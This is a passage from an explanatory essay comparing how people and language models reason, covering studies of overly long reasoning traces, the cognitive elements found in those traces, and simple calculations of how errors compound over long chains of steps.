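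Another weakness of the comparison is that each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle. Having one model attempt the same puzzle many times would show more directly whether it writes more when it is about to fail.

Wang relates the difference to what further work is likely to achieve and how valuable that progress would be. A person who sees no way forward can save time by stopping. For a model whose training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize extra tokens, continuing makes sense even with a 1% chance of success. People and models could follow the same rule for stopping and differ only in what they lose by thinking longer. But DeepSeek-V3, which Wang included because it doesn't reason before answering, also wrote more when it was wrong about relations, so this kind of training isn't the only cause of long wrong answers.

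Long reasoning is often wasteful even when it succeeds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often checks its work several more times after reaching the right answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) finds that additional reasoning brings smaller and smaller gains and can lower accuracy. With its method for limiting reasoning, models used 42% fewer tokens on problems outside mathematics, and average accuracy rose slightly.

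On questions about what one character believes another believes, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that models' errors cluster among extremely long responses, mainly in the hardest set of questions. The length may not have caused the errors, because a hard question could lead to both a long response and a wrong answer.

Models also put the wrong amount of effort into combined problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which researchers joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems and gave them to ten reasoning models. If two unrelated problems take 500 and 800 tokens separately, the pair should take about 1,300. All ten models departed from the expected sums, although most wrote more as a single problem got harder.

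### What the written steps contain

To compare the steps that people and models take, Kargupta, Li and colleagues analysed about 190,000 traces from 18 models, along with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud (*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, 2025). They marked where each trace contained any of 28 elements of reasoning. Five of these concern control, such as choosing a strategy, managing goals and judging one's own progress. Others are operations, such as working backwards from the goal or returning to an earlier point.

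People's traces contained more abstraction and more thinking about concepts. The models more often listed surface details and moved forward one step at a time, with little correction. The gap mattered most in problems without a clear method or a single right answer, such as diagnosing a fault or resolving a dilemma. Successful traces on these problems contained a wide range of elements, including monitoring, but models tended to narrow the range they used.

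Kargupta and colleagues then gave models an outline of the kinds of steps that successful traces had followed. For a diagnosis, this might mean first deciding how to approach the problem and then considering what could cause the fault. The outlines improved performance on problems of this kind by 66.7% in the best case. The models could already carry out the individual steps, so they had lacked the right selection and order. However, an outline can also help by adding information about the problem type.

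With only 54 human recordings, the comparison can miss a lot of variation between people. The recordings also leave out any thoughts that people didn't put into words, as did the spoken reports of de Groot's chess players. De Varda and Fedorenko point out that models' traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so much of the computation probably happens elsewhere in the network and is missing from the traces too.

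These results are compatible with the match between models' token counts and people's response times. A difficult problem takes both people and models more steps, which is enough to make the two measures rise together. People may use the extra steps to look at the problem in a new way, while models may use them to continue with the same approach. This would also fit the finding by Guiomar and colleagues that models which reason at length still gather different evidence than people do.

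People and models may be more alike in how they carry out individual steps than in how they choose them. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. One kind of question says that a city or a painting is north of Ali, then asks where it is after Ali turns around. The answer is still north in both cases, but people were right only 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects. Models made similar errors. The researchers then disturbed parts of the models' networks and found that the match with people depended more on units that respond to specific content, such as the painting, than on units that respond to the abstract structure of the question.

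This supports the idea that quick pattern recognition produces many object-level steps. It doesn't address how people choose the next step, because each question needs only one or two. The study also has a warning for anyone who wants to predict people with a strong reasoner. People averaged 71% correct, and the model whose answers best matched theirs averaged 61%. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and matched people less well. (The models were giving their own answers, and R1 might do better if someone asked it to forecast a person's.)

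### Errors over many steps

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of error and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 100 steps has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. At 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

For a model that learned by imitation, a standard argument makes the outlook worse. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations like those in its examples. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that none of the examples covers, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. An error at the first of T steps then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, which gives

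expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

With an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.55 wrong steps in a chain of 10 and 50.5 in a chain of 100. That is about 92 times as high, because the bound grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Published solutions come close to the conditions for this worst case, since they rarely include a mistake and its correction.

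If the model can recover from errors, the number of wrong steps no longer grows with the square of the chain's length. Suppose that after an error it has a 20% chance at each later step of getting back on course. It then spends about 5% of its steps off course, or on average 4.6 steps in a chain of 100 and 47 in a chain of 1,000. It has about a 95% chance of being on course at the end of either chain. Reinforcement learning can teach this kind of recovery because the model trains on its own attempts, including their mistakes.

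But the model can't detect every error. If it misses one in ten, undetected errors occur at about 0.1% of steps. Around 90% of 100-step chains contain none, but only 37% of 1,000-step chains do. Correction therefore lets chains grow about ten times as long before they fail as often as they did without it.

Evidence about how well models recover from a poor approach is mixed. Oh and Gobet cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that models that start with a poor approach seldom escape it, and their performance drops by nearly 20%. Wang found that failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length. These phrases apparently signalled doubt that did not lead to a solution, although they may just reflect how hard the puzzle was for the model. People make the opposite mistake when they drop a good plan at its first large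 loss.

Correcting errors can also make a model worse at predicting a person, just as checking all 100 of the camera's weaknesses made a program worse at predicting the observer. To predict someone through a long calculation, the model has to predict which of their own errors they will notice, and that depends on when they stop to check.
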